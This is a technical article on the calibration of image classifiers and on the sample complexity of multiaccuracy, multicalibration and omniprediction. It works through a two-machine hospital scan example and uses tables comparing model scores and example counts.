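| Models | Accuracy, smaller and larger dataset | Calibration score, smaller and larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 14 convolutional networks | 82%, 84% | 0.0048, 0.0026 |
| 16 transformers | 81%, 84% | 0.0046, 0.0027 |

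The larger dataset lowered the calibration score by 46% and 41%, both statistically significant differences. Each score is the geometric mean of the ECE and a second measure, which averages the calibration gaps over all 1,000 classes. The model assigns most of these classes a probability near zero for any given image. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and a class-averaged gap of 0.0005 would give a score of 0.005.

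A larger training set does not guarantee a better score. Vision-language models, which learn from very large collections of images with text, averaged 0.0337, worse than the 0.0044 for ordinary models of corresponding designs. The vision-language models had not trained on ImageNet's labels and had to match each image to a class name, so their confidence had to carry over to a new task.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably improve calibration either. A 2022 study found that it improved calibration, and when Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with three older network designs, the average ECE was 27% for the ordinary models and 9% for the robust ones. Across a broader set of 11 pairs, the robust models had a slightly worse calibration score, 0.0068 compared with 0.0056, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

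## Calibration across many groups or for many decisions

A model can be calibrated overall but too confident about scans from one machine and not confident enough about scans from another. Overall calibration takes order 1/ε² examples because the learner may ignore the input. Calibration within many groups can take order 1/ε³ because the learner can no longer do this. Training a model to support good decisions for many different users takes far fewer examples, about as many as training for accuracy alone.

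### Two machines, four requirements

Suppose half of a hospital's scans come from machine A and half from machine B, and half of each machine's scans show a shadow. On machine A, 80% of the scans with a shadow are abnormal, compared with 20% of those without one. On machine B, the shadow is an artefact, and half of the scans are abnormal with or without one.

Let G be a family of groups, with g(x) = 1 if input x belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. Multiaccuracy requires the average stated probability in each group to match the frequency of label 1 there. Its error is

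max over g in G of | E[ g(X) · (Y − f(X)) ] |.

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration, and its error is the larger of the two errors. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group, with error

max over g in G of Σᵥ | E[ g(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (Y − v) ] |.

The sum is over the probabilities v that the model outputs, and 1{f(X) = v} is 1 when the model outputs v and 0 otherwise. The table compares five models, with the two machines as the groups.

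| Machine A (shadow, no shadow) | Machine B (shadow, no shadow) | Calibration error | Multiaccuracy error | Multicalibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that predicts 0.65 and 0.35 satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but not multicalibration. For scans with a shadow, its predictions are too low on machine A and too high on machine B, and these errors cancel. Within each machine, the errors for scans with and without a shadow also cancel. The model in the last row is multicalibrated, even though it gives every scan the same prediction.

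An omnipredictor outputs probabilities that many users can base decisions on. Each user has a loss function and takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were true. For every user in a chosen family, the resulting loss must be at most ε more than that of the best rule in a benchmark class H.

Suppose one user considers a missed abnormality three times as bad as a needless follow-up, and so orders a follow-up whenever the stated probability exceeds 1/4. With the 0.65 and 0.35 model, this user follows up every scan, for an average loss of 0.5 if a needless follow-up counts as 1. Skipping the scans from machine A without a shadow would lower the average loss to 0.45. A user who considers both mistakes equally bad has no extra loss from using this model. If H contains the rule that skips the machine A scans without a shadow, the model is not an omnipredictor for both users,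 but the model that states the true probabilities is. If H contains only rules based on the machine, even the constant model is an omnipredictor for both users.

### Counting the tests

All these requirements can be written as tests. Each test multiplies the error Y − f(X) by a function of the input and the stated probability that takes values between −1 and 1, and requires the average product to be close to zero. Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that on the order of log(N)/ε² examples, up to further logarithmic factors, are enough to pass N such tests to within ε.

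Multiaccuracy has one test per group, so it needs order log|G|/ε² examples, where |G| is the number of groups. Calibration has many more tests. If a model states K different probabilities, there are 2^K ways to give each one a sign, and each way is a test. Multicalibration combines each of these with each group, and the logarithm of the number of tests is then of order log|G| + K. Rounding to K evenly spaced probabilities causes an error of about 1/K, so K has to be about 1/ε. Multicalibration therefore takes order

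log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³

examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the 1/ε³ is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of groups reaches order log⁴(1/ε). It converts the guarantee of the original 2018 algorithm to order 1/ε⁷.

A fixed number of groups requires only order 1/ε² examples. Overlaps between the groups divide the inputs into at most 2^|G| cells, and a learner can predict the observed frequency in each cell using order 2^|G|/ε² examples. The two machines form two cells, but ten overlapping groups can form 1,024, which makes the bound about ten times 1/ε³ at ε = 0.01. The exact rate is still unknown when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, but more slowly than log⁴(1/ε).

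*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* proves a rate of log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) for calibrated multiaccuracy if the model may randomize its predictions. If each input must always receive the same prediction, the rate is log|G|/ε² + (log|G|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3), provided that log|G| is at least of order log(1/ε). The table evaluates these expressions for 100 groups, setting constants to one and omitting other logarithmic factors.

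| Requirement | Leading terms | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy alone | log\|G\|/ε² | 460 | 46,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random predictions | log\|G\|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 780 | 146,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictions | log\|G\|/ε² + (log\|G\|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 1,230 | 404,000 |
| Multicalibration | log\|G\|/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1,460 | 1,050,000 |

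At ε = 0.1, multicalibration takes less than twice as many examples as calibrated multiaccuracy with random predictions. At ε = 0.01, it takes about seven times as many.

### Why many groups force accurate probabilities

The lower bound for multicalibration uses m equally likely inputs on a line, where m is of order 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor. The probability of label 1 never decreases from left to right. The inputs are grouped in pairs, and the learner is given the probability for the left input of each pair. The probability for the right input is either the same or higher by a small amount γ, and the learner has to determine which.

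If the staircase lies between 1/4 and 3/4, γ is 1/(16m) and each pair starts 4γ above the previous one. With m = 16, the pairs start at 0.25, 0.266, 0.281 and so on, and each hidden rise is about 0.004.

Without groups, the learner could be calibrated by predicting the overall frequency for every input. Requiring calibration within each group prevents this, because errors that cancel across all inputs may not cancel within a group. Suppose a model predicts 0.289 for both input 3 and input 9, whose true probabilities are 0.266 and 0.313. The model is calibrated on these two inputs together, but not on a group that contains only one of them.

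The true probability never decreases along the line. So among the inputs assigned any given probability v, the true probability is at most v up to some point and higher than v after it. If we weight the inputs up to that point by +1 and those after it by −1, the errors cannot cancel. A model with little error under these weightings must be close to the true probabilities.

The point where the sign changes depends on v, but the multicalibration error uses the same group for every v. The proof therefore needs a small set of groups from which it can build the weighting for any such point. It splits the inputs before the point into blocks whose lengths are powers of two. For example, the first 11 of 16 inputs form blocks of 8, 2 and 1. For each block length, it uses patterns of +1 and −1 that are constant on each block. For any chosen block, a suitable average of these patterns is 1 on that block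 and close to 0 on the others. Each pattern defines two groups, the inputs marked +1 and those marked −1.

Order log⁴ m groups are enough for this, and they imply that

average distance from the true probabilities ≤ 6(1 + log₂ m) × multicalibration error.

We can therefore identify the whole staircase from any model with small enough multicalibration error. The proof uses only staircases that differ from each other on at least m/16 inputs, so any two are at least γ/16 apart on average. A model within γ/64 of the true staircase is closer to it than to any other.

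The last step is to count the examples needed to identify the staircase. The number of allowed staircases is exponential in m, so the learner needs information proportional to m. Each example concerns a single input, where the candidate probabilities differ by at most γ, so it provides information of order at most γ², or 1/m². The learner therefore needs at least order m ÷ (1/m²) = m³ examples, which is 1/ε³ up to logarithmic factors.

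This argument also covers models that randomize their predictions. But its constants are so poor that even the smallest staircase the proof allows, with 16 inputs, requires ε to be at most about two in a million. The table's figures for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 therefore show how the rates grow, but they are not proven minimum numbers of examples.

### How calibrated multiaccuracy saves examples

Calibrated multiaccuracy needs fewer examples because a model can satisfy it with about 1/√ε different stated probabilities instead of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, that is 10 instead of 100.

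The algorithm in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* first learns a score for each input. It then rounds the score at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, for example, it rounds a score of 0.37 to 0.4 with probability 0.7 and to 0.3 with probability 0.3. The probabilities keep the average prediction for each input equal to its score, so rounding does not affect multiaccuracy.

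Rounding affects calibration, but most of the errors cancel. The inputs rounded to 0.4 include some with lower scores and some with higher ones. If both sides contribute equally, their average score is exactly 0.4. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the errors cancel at every grid point except 0 and 1, which receive scores from one side only. The calibration error from rounding is then about 0.003, and halving the spacing divides it by four. For uneven scores, the algorithm places grid points closer together where scores are more common, so that neighbouring intervals contribute almost equally.

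With K intervals, the rounding error is of order 1/K², whereas the error from ordinary rounding can be as large as order 1/K. K can therefore be of order 1/√ε, so the K/ε² examples needed for calibration become 1/ε^(5/2).

This saving does not extend to multicalibration because the errors would have to cancel within every group. If a group contains only inputs with scores just below 0.4, nothing in that group offsets the upward rounding.

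Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, had already proved the 1/ε^(5/2) lower bound for fixed predictions, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* extends it to random ones. Their proof needs only one test, g(x) = x, which weights each input by its value instead of sorting inputs into groups. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between calibration and multiaccuracy. The learner can verify calibration only if the model predicts few different probabilities, with many examples of each, but multiaccuracy requires the predictions to follow how the true probability varies with x. The lower bound therefore holds even without many groups, although a fixed number of yes-or-no groups requires only on the order of 1/ε² examples.

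### The same prediction for the same input

With random predictions, two patients with identical scans can receive different probabilities. Before June 2026, the best known method for multicalibration with fixed predictions needed about 1/ε⁶ examples. Noarov and Roth reduced this to (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, the same order as with random predictions.

One way to make a randomized model deterministic is to make its random choice for each input once, in advance. This works if every input is rare, because the effects of many independent choices average out. It can fail when some inputs are common. Suppose inputs a and b are equally likely, with labels that are always 0 and 1 respectively, and a model predicts the probability that the label is 1. For a, it predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For b, it predicts 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. This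 model is perfectly calibrated, but fixing either prediction for each input leaves a calibration error of at least 1/6.

If an input is common enough, the learner can estimate its label probability directly. But at a sample size of order 1/ε³, inputs that occur with probability between about ε³ and ε are too common for the first approach and too rare for accurate estimates. Noarov and Roth handle these inputs with confidence intervals, which are narrower for inputs that appear more often in the training data. The random model may only predict probabilities near an input's interval. This leaves little randomness in the predictions for common inputs, so fixing those predictions does little harm.

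Fixed predictions require more examples for calibrated multiaccuracy, as the table for 100 groups shows. The gap disappears when log|G| reaches order 1/ε. Both kinds of prediction then require order 1/ε³ examples, the same as multicalibration.

### Groups too numerous to list

The algorithms that achieve these rates keep a separate weight for every group. This is impractical for some collections of groups, such as all those that a small decision tree could define from a patient's records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can access the groups only through an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle. The learner submits weighted inputs, and the oracle returns the group that best matches the weights.

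In October 2026, Okoroafor proved that order d/ε³ examples and d/ε⁶ oracle calls are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for calibration across a family of groups with VC dimension d. Earlier oracle-based algorithms needed at least order 1/ε⁷ examples. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only order 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 2 million examples, compared with 100 million for Okoroafor's algorithm.

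Learners that make only polynomially many calls cannot avoid the extra factor when d is between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε. In robust learning, by contrast, a learner that can access the class only through robust ERM may need exponentially many calls but no extra examples.

Okoroafor also studies swap multicalibration, which lets the worst group differ for each stated probability. Achieving it takes on the order of d/ε³ examples, even with unlimited computing power.

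Measuring a model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model. For some families of groups, Okoroafor's algorithm can train one efficiently, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the multicalibration error of a given model.

### One model for many decisions

Early methods for omniprediction relied on multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy, so they needed more examples than accuracy does. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, replaced full calibration with a weaker condition called proper calibration. For every threshold θ, it requires

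| E[ s(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ] | ≤ ε,

where s is +1 for stated probabilities below θ and −1 for those above.

Thresholds are enough because a user choosing between two actions only needs to know whether the probability is above some cutoff, such as 1/4 for the user who fears missed abnormalities. Every bounded proper loss is a mixture of losses that each have a single cutoff. Other losses become proper once the user responds optimally to the stated probability.

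Checking full calibration for a model that outputs 100 different probabilities means testing 2^100 sign patterns, but checking only thresholds means testing 101. The natural logarithm of the number of tests falls from 69 to 4.6.

Okoroafor and colleagues combine proper calibration with multiaccuracy on tests derived from the rules in H. To see why this is enough, imagine that labels come from the model's own probabilities instead of the real world:

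- In the imagined world, acting on the stated probabilities is optimal, so no rule in H does better.
- Proper calibration ensures that acting on the stated probabilities leads to almost the same loss in both worlds.
- Multiaccuracy ensures the same for every rule in H.

Acting on the model's predictions is therefore also nearly as good as following the best rule in the real world. This argument doesn't apply to the model that predicts 0.65 and 0.35, because that model isn't multiaccurate. It predicts 0.35 for scans from machine A without a shadow, the group that the lower-loss rule singles out, but only 20% of those scans are abnormal.

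For yes-or-no rules of VC dimension d, omniprediction requires on the order of d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the agnostic rate for accuracy alone. The rate cannot be lower because classification error is one of the losses omniprediction covers. Up to logarithmic factors, a sample large enough to train an accurate classifier is therefore also large enough to train a single model that works for every user with a bounded proper loss.

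The models of Okoroafor and colleagues make randomized predictions. Gibbs and Tibshirani achieved the same rate with deterministic predictions for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth did so for much broader families of losses. When computational limits mean the learner can access H only through ERM, the method of Okoroafor and colleagues needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, and they leave open whether fewer would suffice.

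The guarantee also depends on limiting H. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that if H contained every possible rule, an omnipredictor would have to approximate the true probabilities. When these can be any function of ten coordinates that doesn't change too steeply, approximating them with an average error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10^12 examples.

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) measure how much users could gain by correcting a model's probabilities before acting on them. No finite sample is enough to estimate this gain if users may apply any correction, even if the correction must change gradually. A finite sample is enough if the corrected probability can never fall as the stated probability rises, because each cutoff on the corrected probability then splits the stated probabilities at a single point. Isotonic regression, a recalibration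 method that fits a non-decreasing step function to held-out labels, does nearly as well as the best such correction for all bounded proper losses at once.

The next table compares these requirements at ε = 0.01, with constants set to one and logarithmic factors left out. It uses the same VC dimension d for both the benchmark rules and the groups. The value d = 3,073 is the VC dimension of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images.

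| Requirement | d = 10 | d = 3,073 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for one loss, or omniprediction | 100,000 | 30.7 million |
| Multicalibration, unlimited computing power | 1.1 million | 31.7 million |
| Multicalibration through an ERM oracle | 10 million | 3.1 billion |

Serving many users requires almost no additional examples. Making every stated probability match the actual frequency within every group adds 1/ε³ examples, which is a million here. This makes the total 11 times as large for d = 10 but only 3% larger for d = 3,073. With an ERM oracle, the total is 100 times the number needed for accuracy in both columns. For d = 10 this is only an upper bound, because the proof that the extra examples are necessary requires d to be at least about 1/ε.
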